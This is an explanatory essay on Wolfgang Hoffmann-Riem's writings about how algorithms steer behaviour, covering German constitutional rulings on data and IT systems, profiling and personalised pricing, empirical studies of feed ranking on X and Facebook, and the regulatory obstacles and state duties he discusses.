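# Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem's "Verhaltenssteuerung durch Algorithmen" (2017): algorithms that steer behaviour and the law's response

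## The article, its author and the German legal ideas behind it

"Verhaltenssteuerung durch Algorithmen – Eine Herausforderung für das Recht" ("Steering behaviour by algorithms: a challenge for the law") is an essay by Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a German public lawyer and former constitutional judge. It opens volume 142 (2017) of *Archiv des öffentlichen Rechts*, a German journal of constitutional and administrative law. Its thesis, as the title indicates, is that algorithms steer what people do and that lawyers have to find a response. Hoffmann-Riem does not treat the algorithm itself as new, and he points out on the second and third pages that step-by-step instructions for solving problems are older than the computer.

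Hoffmann-Riem expanded the argument in *Recht im Sog der digitalen Transformation* (2022) ("Law in the pull of the digital transformation"), an open-access book of more than 340 pages. He argues that a few global IT companies have gained power over information, and through it over people's experiences, values and conduct. In his view, there are not yet sufficiently effective safeguards against the abuse of this power.

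In the preface to the book, dated November 2021, Hoffmann-Riem writes that he draws on several of his earlier publications on digitalization, sets their separate questions in a larger context and adds newer developments. A passage in the book is therefore good evidence of what he thought in 2021 but weaker evidence of what he wrote in the 2017 article. Some of the book, such as the pages on the pandemic and on the EU's draft regulation of artificial intelligence, cannot come from the article. The title, the place of publication and the remark on the age of algorithms come from the article, while the definitions of steering, of the state's duties and of self-regulation given below come from the book.

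The steering of behaviour also went from being the subject of a whole essay in 2017 to filling one of twenty-five chapters in 2022. That chapter is about eight pages long, and he presents the topic as one of several illustrations of the digital transformation.

Between the 2017 article and the 2022 book, Hoffmann-Riem edited a 2018 collection on the regulation of big data, meaning very large and varied data sets and their automated analysis, and contributed an essay to it. In March 2020 the Bucerius Law School in Hamburg held a workshop for his eightieth birthday, and the public lawyer Martin Eifert edited the papers. In the preface to *Digitale Disruption und Recht*, Eifert (2020) mentions a series of fundamental essays by Hoffmann-Riem on digitalization and especially the spread of algorithms. The 2017 article fits that description. Eifert also distinguishes transformation, which is continuous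 change, from disruption, which is a break that cuts off existing paths of development. Both terms reappear in the first chapter of the 2022 book.

### The author

Hoffmann-Riem, born in 1940, taught public law and administrative science at the University of Hamburg from 1974 to 2008. From 1979 to 1995 he also directed the Hans Bredow Institute, a media research centre in the same city. This background shows in his treatment of search engines and social networks. He concedes that newspapers and broadcasters also filter information and influence what people value and do, but he thinks the digital means are considerably stronger, in quantity and in kind.

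His second field was the relation between law and innovation, for which he founded a research centre in Hamburg in 1995. Eifert credits him with founding this branch of German legal scholarship, though in a birthday volume. The field explains why his work on algorithms is not hostile to the technology. He wants law that keeps desirable innovations possible and contains their risks, and he counts new forms of organisation and new habits of life as innovations, as well as new machines.

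After two years as Hamburg's minister of justice, Hoffmann-Riem served as a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court from December 1999 to April 2008. His responsibilities there included freedom of expression, freedom of the press and data protection.

### Why lawyers speak of steering

A lawyer trained in the traditional way examines a legal act, such as a permit or a police order, for errors, asking whether the authority read the statute correctly and whether its decision would survive in court. Hoffmann-Riem considers this examination necessary but insufficient. He also asks whether the rule has the effects its makers intended and avoids the ones they did not want. He calls legal action aimed at such effects "legal steering" (*rechtliche Steuerung*). The approach belongs to a reform movement in German administrative law, the "New Administrative Law Scholarship", which he helped to start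 in the early 1990s. Its supporters want jurists to solve problems and help design rules as well as interpret texts.

A legal rule can be applied without error and still fail in its purpose, and the rule on consent to data processing may be an example. A court can check whether a user validly agreed to let a company process personal data. But Hoffmann-Riem doubts that the rule protects users in practice, because they can hardly tell what their data are worth to the company and so have little chance of making an informed decision.

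The text of a statute is only one of many causes of a law's effects. An authority's staff, organisation and procedures also influence the result, as does the market in which people act. Instead of issuing commands, a government can also publish product recommendations, pay subsidies or impose levies. Scholars call this wider set of ways to order conduct "governance", and traditionally distinguish markets, hierarchies, negotiations and networks. Hoffmann-Riem adds steering by algorithm to the list.

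That step makes software a subject for lawyers even where it has no basis in statute. Hoffmann-Riem calls the phenomenon "steering by technology" (*Technosteuerung*). He prefers this to the more common "technoregulation" because German jurists mostly reserve "regulation" for state intervention. His examples range from search rankings to self-driving cars.

Using the word "steering" for both law and software risks hiding a difference between them. Both affect conduct, but software leaves people less chance to object. A statute is public, and a person can read it, dispute it in court or break it. Hoffmann-Riem stresses that users often do not notice a default setting or a filter.

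### Two rulings on data and computers

The Basic Law, the German constitution of 1949, opens with a list of fundamental rights. Historically, these are defences (*Abwehrrechte*) that let a person demand that the state refrain from an intrusion it cannot justify. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down statutes that violate them. Two of its rulings form the background to what Hoffmann-Riem writes about data, and both initially served as defences of this kind.

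The first arose when citizens challenged the statute ordering a national census. In December 1983 the Court recognised a right to informational self-determination (BVerfGE 65, 1), which in principle lets people decide on the disclosure and use of their personal data. The Basic Law does not state this right, so the judges derived it from human dignity in Article 1 and the free development of personality in Article 2. They reasoned in part that people who cannot tell what others know about them may change their behaviour and give up the use of their freedoms. German data protection law developed from this right, and Hoffmann-Riem also traces its influence in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

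In February 2008 the Court had to judge a statute of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia that allowed secret online searches (BVerfGE 120, 274). In such a search, officials enter a computer through the network, usually by planting spy software, and read what is on it. In the account that Hoffmann-Riem gives, the Court's argument ran in three steps:

1. The right of 1983 protected people mainly against particular intrusions into particular personal interests.
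2. Complex, networked devices had changed the facts on which this protection rested, because whoever enters such a system can analyse far more than a single piece of information.
3. Protection therefore had to begin with the system as a whole, whether or not anyone intercepted a specific communication.

The result was a new right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. Confidentiality means that outsiders do not read a system's contents, and integrity means that they do not tamper with it. In 2016 the Court made clear that the right also covers data on external servers, such as cloud storage, if the user legitimately relies on their confidentiality (BVerfGE 141, 220). Neither right is absolute. Under strict conditions, a statute may allow the authorities to infiltrate a computer to avert especially grave dangers.

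Hoffmann-Riem had no part in the census ruling, which came sixteen years before he joined the Court. He was the reporting judge in the 2008 case. He notes this in the book, where he also lists rulings on the bugging of homes, the computerised screening of personal records for suspects and the automatic reading of number plates. A reporting judge prepares the case and drafts the opinion. The eight judges of the chamber then deliberate and decide together, so he did not create the right alone, though he probably had a large influence on it. He left the Court about five weeks after the judgment.

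Hoffmann-Riem insists that the judges did not freely invent either right but developed what Articles 1 and 2 already contained. He helped write the decision on the second right, which readers may want to take into account. For algorithms, the judges' method matters more than whether it is called invention or development. They identified the factual assumptions behind an old guarantee, found that technology had made them outdated, and adjusted the guarantee so that it kept its purpose. He recommends the same procedure for the digital transformation in general. But he doubts it will be enough, and says legislators have to change the rules where the upheaval is too deep for interpretation to address.

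### What the state owes when private firms hold the power

Both rulings concerned intrusions by the state. Fundamental rights do not directly bind private companies, such as those that own search engines and social networks. These companies have fundamental rights too, including the freedom to pursue a business and the protection of property. Yet the large platforms have collected data that, according to Hoffmann-Riem, is more extensive, more varied and open to more intensive analysis than anything a state can lawfully obtain. He explains that in the 2022 book he therefore turns from state surveillance, the subject of much of his earlier career, to the power of private parties over one another.

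German constitutional law can address this situation through the state's duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*). Besides giving individuals a defence, a fundamental right can require the state to shield people's freedoms from harm by other private parties. Legislators can meet this duty with commands and prohibitions, rules on organisation and procedure, or requirements for the design of technology. Courts contribute by interpreting private law, such as contract law, in the light of fundamental rights. Lawyers call this the indirect horizontal effect of those rights. It is horizontal because it concerns relations between citizens, and indirect because it works through ordinary law. The Federal Constitutional Court laid the basis for this doctrine in 1958, in a dispute over a call to boycott a film (BVerfGE 7, 198).

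How much protection the state owes depends on factors such as the imbalance between the parties, the importance of a service to society and the social power of one side. In a 2011 ruling on demonstrations at Frankfurt airport (BVerfGE 128, 226), the Court added that the indirect effect of fundamental rights can bind private parties as closely as the state, particularly once they grow into a comparable position. The ruling was not about the internet, but a dominant platform could be seen as holding such a position. Hoffmann-Riem nevertheless rejects binding platforms directly to fundamental rights. He argues that this would have serious consequences for the whole legal order and that the constitution does not require it.

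The mandate to guarantee (*Gewährleistungsauftrag*) is wider than a duty to protect, which arises when a right is threatened. The mandate obliges the state to ensure that freedoms and institutions work, including where private firms provide the service. The model is the privatisation of the German post and telephone system in the 1990s. The state stopped running the service, but a new Article 87f of the Basic Law obliged it to guarantee adequate and sufficient provision throughout the country.

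Hoffmann-Riem extends this idea far beyond the telephone network. In his view the mandate needs no express clause, because it follows from the fundamental rights combined with the constitution's commitments to democracy, the rule of law and the welfare state. He applies it to the EU as well. If protection fails, the state has a fallback responsibility and may have to cushion the damage or build infrastructure itself. The weakness of such a broad derivation is that it gives legislators a reason to act but little guidance on which rules to enact. He accepts that they must first work out the mandate field by field, in areas such as labour, copyright and commercial law.

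One way of doing so is regulated self-regulation (*regulierte Selbstregulierung*). Hoffmann-Riem uses the term where the state relies on private actors to create order with some autonomy, but intervenes so that they also respect the public interest. The state can set requirements, offer incentives or create bodies in which the parties negotiate. This differs from plain self-regulation, in which companies or associations write rules that others come to follow, such as technical standards. It also differs from co-regulation, in which public and private actors make the rules together.

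German media law, for example, requires journalistic websites to observe recognised professional standards. Publishers no longer face sanctions from the regional media authority if they accept the code and complaints procedure of the German Press Council, or if they submit to a recognised self-monitoring body and comply with its measures. Hoffmann-Riem classifies this as societal self-regulation, but the boundaries between his categories are not sharp, since the statutory reward for taking part brings the example close to his own definition of regulated self-regulation.

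He had applied the concept to the digital world before the article appeared. *Neue Macht- und Verantwortungsstrukturen in der digitalen Welt*, a volume of symposium papers edited by Fehling and Schliesky (2016), contains his essay on self-regulation "in the digital context". The 2022 book uses the essay's title word for word as a chapter heading. Regulated self-regulation requires a state strong enough to set the framework, and in 2021 Hoffmann-Riem found that the state still lacked this power over the platform markets.

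## How algorithms steer behaviour, and how strong the effect is

Hoffmann-Riem writes in the 2022 book that a single algorithm usually has little use on its own. It becomes useful as part of an algorithmic system, in which software processes many kinds of data for somebody's purposes. How well and how fairly the system works depends on those purposes, the skill of the programmers and the quality of the data, so one firm can treat people well and another badly using the same algorithm.

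Hoffmann-Riem calls algorithmic systems sociotechnical because people design, introduce and correct them. But systems that learn from data can change their decision rules after the programmers have finished, sometimes in ways the programmers can no longer reconstruct.

Hoffmann-Riem deliberately uses a broad term, "steering by technology". He avoids "normative technology", which some authors use, because he fears readers would take it to mean only technology that enforces legal norms. His term covers both a search engine that lists one shop first and a lock that keeps a drunk driver from starting the car. The drawback is that it groups together effects of very different strength, since a shopper can scroll past the first shop but the driver cannot use the car.

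### Arranging what people see

A news feed is the stream of posts that a social network shows when a user opens it. Ranking software scores the candidate posts and sets their order. The communication researcher Katzenbach (2018), in *Die Ordnung der Algorithmen* ("The order of algorithms"), describes Facebook's feed as a selection meant to produce as much "engagement", or interaction on the platform, as possible. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured how far ranking can change what people see on X, formerly Twitter. They compared the first hundred posts that the same users would get in the ranked feed and in one that showed the newest posts first. Posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists 27 per cent more often.

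Search engines filter and order their results in a similar way, and Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the order of results influenced both users' behaviour and their political beliefs. Autocomplete influences users earlier, by suggesting ways to finish a query after they type a few letters. They may then click on a question they had not meant to ask. Hoffmann-Riem objects that users often cannot tell well enough how this function affects them.

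Default settings narrow a person's room for action to one option or a few. An online shop can also leave every option available but make some hard to find. For instance, a filter may push a suitable product so far down that the customer never learns of it. He could still buy it, but he can no longer choose among all the options that are formally open.

The account is strongest here, because none of these techniques has to persuade anyone. To get readers to buy a product, a newspaper must praise it, and readers can discount the praise. A website can steer buyers without praising anything, by putting the rival product on page nine of its results.

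Outsiders can also exploit the platforms. Hoffmann-Riem gives the example of social bots, automated accounts that pose as people, in the 2016 Brexit referendum campaign. Bots can share a post so often that a minority opinion looks like the majority opinion. People who disagree may then keep quiet, an effect the German opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called the spiral of silence.

### From a click to a price

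The means described so far could treat every user alike, but profiling lets a firm tailor them to the individual. An invented example illustrates the steps Hoffmann-Riem describes. A man who wants to buy hiking boots online has recently searched for mountain huts, clicked on links about knee pain and read reviews of expensive tents. Software evaluates these traces and infers a profile of his interests, likely age and income, and perhaps his health. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling in this way, as automated processing of personal data to assess or predict such things as someone's economic situation, health or preferences.

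The software then compares his profile with others and assigns him to a group, or cluster, of people who left similar traces. If most members of this group bought their boots within two days and seldom compared prices, the firm predicts that he will do the same. It can then show him an advertisement for the most expensive model. It can also give him a nudge, a small prompt that makes one choice easier without forbidding the others, for example by preselecting express delivery. Or it can charge him more than other customers because it guesses that he will pay. Hoffmann-Riem mentions flight bookings as an example of such pricing and notes that political parties can target election propaganda by the same method.

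Data analysts distinguish three stages of analysis. Descriptive analytics sorts the data, predictive analytics estimates what is likely to happen, and prescriptive analytics recommends what to do about it.

The firm never learns why people in the group buy quickly. They may live far from any shop, or a few rich members may distort the average. The prediction rests on a correlation between certain traces and certain purchases. This is good enough for the firm, which earns money if the guess is right for most customers. But a careful pensioner whose clicks resemble a spendthrift's pays more, and because he sees only his own price, he is unlikely to find out. Hoffmann-Riem sees the grouping itself as a danger to self-determination, because the firm treats information merely inferred from others as if it had been collected from the person himself.

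Hoffmann-Riem gives no figures in this chapter on how often firms set individual prices or how much more people buy after a well-targeted advertisement. His sequence explains how such steering can work but does not show how much it achieves.

### Officials, cars and copied music

Some systems steer the people who exercise public power. In predictive policing, software evaluates crime statistics, victim profiles and sometimes personal data to estimate where and on what occasions offences are likely, or which groups are likely to commit them. According to Hoffmann-Riem, this steers behaviour indirectly in two ways. Potential offenders may stay away if they expect the police, and the police plan their patrols by the forecast. The second effect is more interesting for a public lawyer, because an officer who follows the forecast is still the person who stops somebody in the street.

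Predictive policing also relies on correlations rather than causes, and its errors do more harm than overcharging a customer. If officers find more offences wherever the software sends them, their reports may also confirm the next forecast. Hoffmann-Riem notes that several US states similarly use algorithms to estimate whether offenders will reoffend. Critics there have called the predictions poor and biased.

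In other cases the rule is built into an object. Copy protection on a DVD blocks copying, so the rights holder does not need to sue anyone. As Katzenbach puts it, the law's distinction between allowed and not allowed becomes a distinction between possible and impossible. But copyright law permits some uses without the owner's consent, and Katzenbach lists several that copy protection regularly hinders, such as copying a song for a school lesson or making a parody. The rights holder thus gets more control than the legislature granted. Hoffmann-Riem concedes this in a footnote.

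In Hoffmann-Riem's example of an alcohol interlock, which keeps a car from starting if the driver has drunk too much, the driver installs the device voluntarily to help himself obey a rule he accepts. A lock that stops the car from exceeding a maximum speed can serve the same purpose. The buyer of a DVD has made no such choice. Whether steering through objects restricts a person's freedom therefore depends a good deal on who chose the device.

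Hoffmann-Riem expects this kind of steering to become more important, and he partly welcomes it. Individuals find it increasingly hard to defend their rights in court against dangers they don't understand. Services with data protection built in from the start can partly make up for this. But he adds that the same techniques serve purposes the law disapproves of.

### Rules in code and rules in law

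The copy-protection case raises the question of how a rule in code differs from a legal one. People usually interpret a legal rule and apply it to the case. When a statute requires a licence holder to be "reliable", an official has to work out what the word means for this applicant. In security law, the graver the threatened harm, the lower the probability needed to justify intervention, and someone has to weigh severity against probability. Even a factual claim counts as true in an administrative court only if the judges are convinced of it.

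Hoffmann-Riem does not see this openness as a defect. The law allows a range of defensible decisions, and officials' experience, their organisation and the procedure influence which one they choose. Anyone who disagrees with the result can appeal. Over the years, courts can also reinterpret the same wording to correct an old mistake or respond to new circumstances.

A conventional computer program needs unambiguous symbols and steps defined in advance. If it assesses applicants for reliability, for example, its programmers must decide what "reliable" means before anyone applies, and the program uses that definition for everyone. According to Hoffmann-Riem, the makers' purposes, values and past experience enter the technology and lose their original context. A person can restore some of that context by supplying information about the particular case.

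Hoffmann-Riem discusses a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash and will hit either an elderly cyclist or a group of teenagers. A human driver decides in the moment, and a court can later hold that the driver acted unlawfully but without guilt, whereas programmers have to write the choice down in advance for all such crashes. Hoffmann-Riem asks whether anyone may make that choice in advance, and by what criteria, but leaves the question open.

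Some legal rules lack the openness Hoffmann-Riem describes. A rule that consists of a number, such as a speed limit, leaves little to interpret and is easy to put into code. The Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a German research centre on information technology in government, has proposed standardising legal language so that machines can apply more of the law. Hoffmann-Riem rejects the idea, arguing that it contradicts almost everything scholars have found out about language and about how legal norms can fit different situations.

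Hoffmann-Riem perhaps judges the law too favourably. Discretion leaves room for an official's prejudices as well as his experience, and an appeal takes time and money. A program at least applies the same rule to the next applicant. Still, an applicant who thinks the rule itself is wrong for his case needs somebody with the power to listen to him, which a program cannot provide.

The comparison also fits some kinds of steering better than others. Copy protection replaces a legal rule with a technical barrier, whereas a news feed usually applies no legal rule and its user can scroll past what it shows. Katzenbach warns against assuming that technology determines what people do. He observes that people still speed over speed bumps and enter buildings without a key, though both take more effort. In his view, technology makes some conduct more likely than other conduct, and experiments are needed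 to measure by how much.

### Filter bubbles and altered feeds

The best-known claim about the strength of the effect is the filter-bubble thesis, named after a 2011 book by the American activist Eli Pariser. According to this thesis, platforms mostly show people information that agrees with their existing views, because their past clicks suggest they prefer it. Hoffmann-Riem reports this as an assumption. He does state as a fact that IT companies deliberately influence how people take in information, and he thinks this can affect their values, their feelings and even their curiosity about the unexpected. But he supposes that the success of such efforts also depends on whether people use other sources, including traditional media and conversation, and he says much research remains to be done. He writes only that nobody can rule out wider effects, such as the fragmentation of society.

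The caution was justified, because three years before Hoffmann-Riem completed the book, Katzenbach had concluded that systematic analyses had so far produced evidence against the filter-bubble hypothesis, and that the evidence for a harmful reordering of public debate was still anecdotal.

Newer data from X provide little support for the thesis. Among the political posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded for Democrats, 9.3 per cent in the ranked feed were conservative, against 5.4 per cent in the chronological one. Both feeds were rather one-sided, but the chronological feed, which contained only accounts the users had chosen to follow, was more so. Activists were an exception, since the ranking favoured those from the user's own camp more strongly.

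However, a ranking may influence people without enclosing them in a bubble. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to give consenting users of both platforms a chronological feed during the 2020 American election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with a politically mixed audience. That last result fits the filter-bubble thesis better than the data from X do. Yet after three months the researchers found no significant change in the users' political knowledge, positions on issues or affective polarization, which is the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the opposing one.

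Gauthier and colleagues tested whether ranking affects opinions as well as habits. They suspected that switching an algorithm off comes too late to reveal the effects it has already had, so they also tested switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. The main sample had 4,965 people, of whom 1,206 had used the chronological feed before.

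In this smaller group, the ranked feed moved opinions to the right. About 25 per cent of those who switched to it called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Across all questions on policy and current events, opinions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

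The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed in the meantime. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account at the end, against 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. Their chronological feeds also contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts by then. Users who later turn the ranking off still follow the accounts they found through it. This would also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes.

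This result is the most useful for Hoffmann-Riem's argument because a temporary change in the order of posts led people to make choices that outlasted it. But the data on followed accounts cover only 556 of the 1,206 people, and those who used the chronological feed had chosen it themselves and may differ from other users in unmeasured ways. Democrats' views hardly changed, and the effect was measured on only one platform during one summer.

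These two studies compared a platform's own ranking with no ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues created their own ranking for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which identified political posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. The team did not need X's direct cooperation, Stanford University (2025) reported when *Science* published the research.

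The researchers followed 1,256 participants for ten days in the summer of 2024 and altered their feeds for the last seven. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The true effects could be considerably smaller or larger, since the margin of error for the first figure runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Participants also felt less angry and sad while reading the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this effect had faded by the final survey. The researchers detected no significant change in time spent, posts or shares. The Facebook and Instagram results were the reverse, with a change in behaviour but not in attitudes.

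About three quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X. That figure includes control groups, whose feeds the extension had not reordered, but it still supports Hoffmann-Riem's view that people can fail to notice the filter that influences them.

A larger and longer test suggests that such effects last but stay small. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people installed an extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Five groups each got a different new ranking. One favoured posts with signs of compassion or curiosity, and another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other shrank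 by about 1.5 degrees, whereas over recent decades it had grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year.

Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit and rose by 19 on X, so a platform could apparently adopt a less divisive ranking without losing much of its users' time. The researchers expect a stronger effect if a platform did this, though only a platform could test that properly. Their extension could not reach phone apps, and it gave people no reason to write their posts differently.

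## Why law struggles to control algorithms, and what he asks of the state

Parliaments could forbid many of the techniques described so far, but according to Hoffmann-Riem, it is difficult to make such a ban effective. His 2022 book has one chapter on features of digital technology that hinder the law and another on the economic power of the large IT companies.

### Obstacles to legal control

Hoffmann-Riem compares data with crude oil. Oil is visible and disappears when burned, whereas outsiders can follow a flow of data only with special technical effort, and a firm can use the same data repeatedly. This opacity helps firms hide what they do with data, and sometimes helps them hide the resulting income from, for instance, the tax office. In spring 2018 it emerged that the firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on some 87 million Facebook users without their consent. The data came from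 a survey app that most of these people had never used. They had only been in contact with someone who had.

Complexity makes it hard to say who is responsible. In a house where software links the power supply, heating and kitchen appliances, for example, a heating failure may be due to a device, the software, a provider's service or the data fed into the system, and a different company may be responsible for each. An owner who wants damages has to find out which of them caused the failure.

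Learning systems are also hard to supervise because they can change after they are tested. Suppose an authority tests a credit-scoring program in January. By June the program has learned from thousands of new cases and rejects people it would have accepted before, so the test results are out of date. Data protection law has a similar problem, because it requires a firm to specify the purpose when it collects the data, but much of the value of big data lies in uses that nobody foresaw. Hoffmann-Riem concludes that the requirement has practically no effect on big data.

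Legislators are also slow. Olaf Scholz, then mayor of Hamburg, opened the symposium behind Fehling and Schliesky's volume by saying that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, while the social network Google+ took about six months. He said new services are often part of daily life before lawmakers notice them. Google closed the consumer version of Google+ in 2019, so a law written for that network would soon have been obsolete.

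Firms can choose their regulator by choosing the country they settle in. Hoffmann-Riem mentions companies that settle in an EU state with weak supervision, such as Ireland for data protection. The GDPR also covers firms that serve the European market from elsewhere, but it can be hard to enforce against them. In his report for 2019, Saxony's data protection commissioner said his office had trouble with companies based only abroad, especially if they had not named a representative in the EU. He would have had to go through diplomatic channels and saw no way to do so.

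Lawyers must also decide which field of law a problem belongs to. In 2019 the German competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, prohibited parts of Facebook's terms of use. The dispute turned on a data protection question, whether users had freely agreed to let Facebook collect data on what they did elsewhere on the internet. The authority found that many had not, and treated this as an abuse of market power. Lawyers may need to use other fields of law in this way because data protection law covers only personal data, while algorithmic systems also use other data and affect other interests, from fair competition to education. Eifert observes that the legal system tends to build on existing rules instead of creating new ones, which may explain why German lawyers relied on data protection for so long.

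The concentration of power in a few firms makes all these obstacles worse. Hoffmann-Riem draws on economics to explain this concentration. A search engine or network costs a great deal to build but little to extend to one more user, and a network becomes more useful as more people join. The winning firms can use their profits to enter neighbouring markets or buy young competitors. Users also provide attention and data instead of money, so they cannot compare prices.

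He believes the industry would very probably have become less concentrated if firms and users had dealt with each other through prices. This is the weakest part of the explanation, because his own list of the most powerful companies includes Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Samsung, which all charge customers for much of what they sell. The lack of prices may explain why users get a poor bargain from Facebook or Google, but it cannot be the main reason technology companies grow so large.

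Large platforms also make rules for others, which Hoffmann-Riem considers largely governance without government. He follows the jurist Heike Schweitzer, who calls these platforms "private legislators". eBay sets out how buyers and sellers conclude a contract, and Airbnb sets the conditions for cancelling a booking. Some of these rules are in the terms of use, but others are built into the website's design, where nobody can read them.

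Scholz was more confident. He said that democratic states have the power to legislate and no reason to act as if they were weak. He pointed to the ride service Uber Pop, which could not operate lawfully unless parliament changed the law on passenger transport. But this example favours the state, because the law already required a permit and an inspector can stop a car in the street. A ranking is harder to challenge, because the authority must first find out how it works.

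### Why individual lawsuits achieve little

German law traditionally protects people by letting them sue. The pensioner who overpays for his boots formally has that right, but he does not know he has overpaid. Even if he suspected it, he would need evidence that only the shop has, and the case would probably cost more than the boots.

A person who sues would then have difficulty proving the case, because liability usually depends on showing that one thing caused another, and the software has found only a correlation. Courts can ease the burden of proof, and Hoffmann-Riem does not rule out that lawyers may learn to rely on correlations, which sometimes predict better than a human's causal theory. Neither approach helps a person who has no reason to go to court.

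Some harms have no obvious plaintiff. If social bots distort a public debate, hardly any reader can show a personal loss. The case for supervision by public bodies is therefore strong even for someone who doubts that platforms change many opinions. An authority can demand documents, compare thousands of prices and act without waiting for a victim to complain.

### From fundamental rights to a duty of the state

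Fundamental rights began as defences against the state, but Hoffmann-Riem argues that private firms can now restrict freedom in a comparable way. The best support for his argument is a November 2019 ruling of the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfGE 152, 152) in a dispute over an online press archive. The judges wrote that powerful companies increasingly influence public opinion, people's opportunities and their part in social life, and that people can hardly avoid handing over large amounts of personal data if they want to use the basic services these companies provide.

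This premise is about dependence on platforms, so it can hold even though researchers measured only small effects when they altered news feeds. Someone who needs an account for work is in a weak position even if the feed never changes their mind. However, the comparison with the state is limited, because platforms cannot imprison people or levy taxes.

Hoffmann-Riem next relies on the state's duty to protect. Under this duty, it should not matter much whether the threat comes from an official or a company. He adds the state's wider mandate to guarantee, which can require legislators to keep markets open and opinions diverse before anyone is harmed.

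The argument so far is persuasive, but it does not lead to any particular measure. The Constitutional Court generally leaves legislators wide discretion in how they protect people. It objects if they do nothing, or if their measures are plainly unsuitable or fall far short of the goal. A protective law also may not restrict the companies' rights disproportionately. Many different statutes could meet these requirements.

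Two decisions from 2021 illustrate how rarely the duty becomes specific. In June, in a case about security gaps in computer systems, the Court found a concrete duty to protect where the authorities know of a gap that manufacturers and users do not know about. Even then, a statute that meets strict conditions may allow the police to exploit the gap to counter especially grave dangers.

In March the Court had ruled in a climate case that the state may have to act now to preserve the freedom of future generations. Hoffmann-Riem sees a parallel because today's decisions about technology can also narrow later choices. But he concedes that the ruling relied on Article 20a of the Basic Law, which protects the natural foundations of life, and that the Basic Law has no equivalent provision for the digital world. He concludes that precautions for future freedom in the digital world are constitutionally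 legitimate, "if not required". His argument supports the claim that they are legitimate better than the claim that they are required. It gives legislators good reasons to act, and they must defend each measure on its merits.

### How far fundamental rights bind the firms

The ruling of November 2019 also concerned the companies' own obligations. The judges drew on the Frankfurt airport ruling and said such strict obligations might apply to firms that provide the framework for public communication. In May of that year, in a case about Facebook, a panel of the Court had left open what exactly follows for social networks, but it mentioned the network's dominance, its orientation and how much people depend on it as possible criteria.

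Hoffmann-Riem expects the Court to tighten these obligations but still rejects binding platforms directly. He prefers obligations that depend on how much power a firm has and how it uses that power. A service that passes on other people's messages without selecting them owes less than a platform that sorts content, manipulates users or favours its own products. The obligations grow if users have no comparable alternative.

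A July 2021 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, shows what the indirect route means in practice. The judges accepted that Facebook may in principle delete posts and block accounts under its own community standards. But it must tell users about a deletion at least afterwards and about a planned block in advance, give reasons, and reconsider the case after hearing their reply. Facebook can therefore set rules for speech that a state authority could not, but it owes users a procedure similar to the one an authority would owe them. The compromise is sensible, although it helps only people who notice what happened. Users may get no notice at all when the ranking moves their posts to the bottom.

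### Why consent is not enough

Much data processing is lawful because the user has agreed to it. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if people give it freely and know what it covers. Hoffmann-Riem calls this freedom a fiction when someone needs a service for work and every comparable provider demands the same consent. In 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had no serious doubts that Facebook was abusing its dominance. The court objected that users could not choose a version that relied only on the data they disclosed on Facebook itself.

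Even free and well-informed consent covers only the person who gives it. A voice assistant in a flat may record visitors who never consented. Firms can also avoid asking for consent by inferring a person's traits from his group, although the rules on consent would apply if they collected the same facts from him. Hoffmann-Riem therefore wants equivalent protection against such inferences.

Hoffmann-Riem does not want to abolish consent. He has no objection to it where a firm needs the data to provide or improve the service, and he accepts that firms may earn a reasonable amount from advertising. He rejects the idea that users could claim a full share of the profits, because one person's data usually contribute little to those profits.

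### What he asks for

The demands that follow come from the 2022 book, and none can be reliably credited to the 2017 article. Parts of the reasoning are older than both. Hoffmann-Riem refers to his 2016 monograph on innovation for the state's mandate and the protective side of fundamental rights. His distinction between kinds of self-regulation probably goes back to his essay in the volume by Fehling and Schliesky. He may well have used these ideas in 2017, but anything that relies on the court decisions of 2019 to 2021 must be later.

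**Transparency.** Users of social bots should have to label them, so that readers know they are dealing with a machine. Firms should write clear terms of use that explain how they plan to use big data and artificial intelligence and to whom they pass data on. For some kinds of analysis, legislators could also require firms to document each transfer, including transfers of data that the software itself has generated. Regulators may need to examine a technology's social consequences before and after its introduction. Long explanations to users would achieve little, since hardly anyone reads them, but records are more useful to an authority with the time and expertise to check them.

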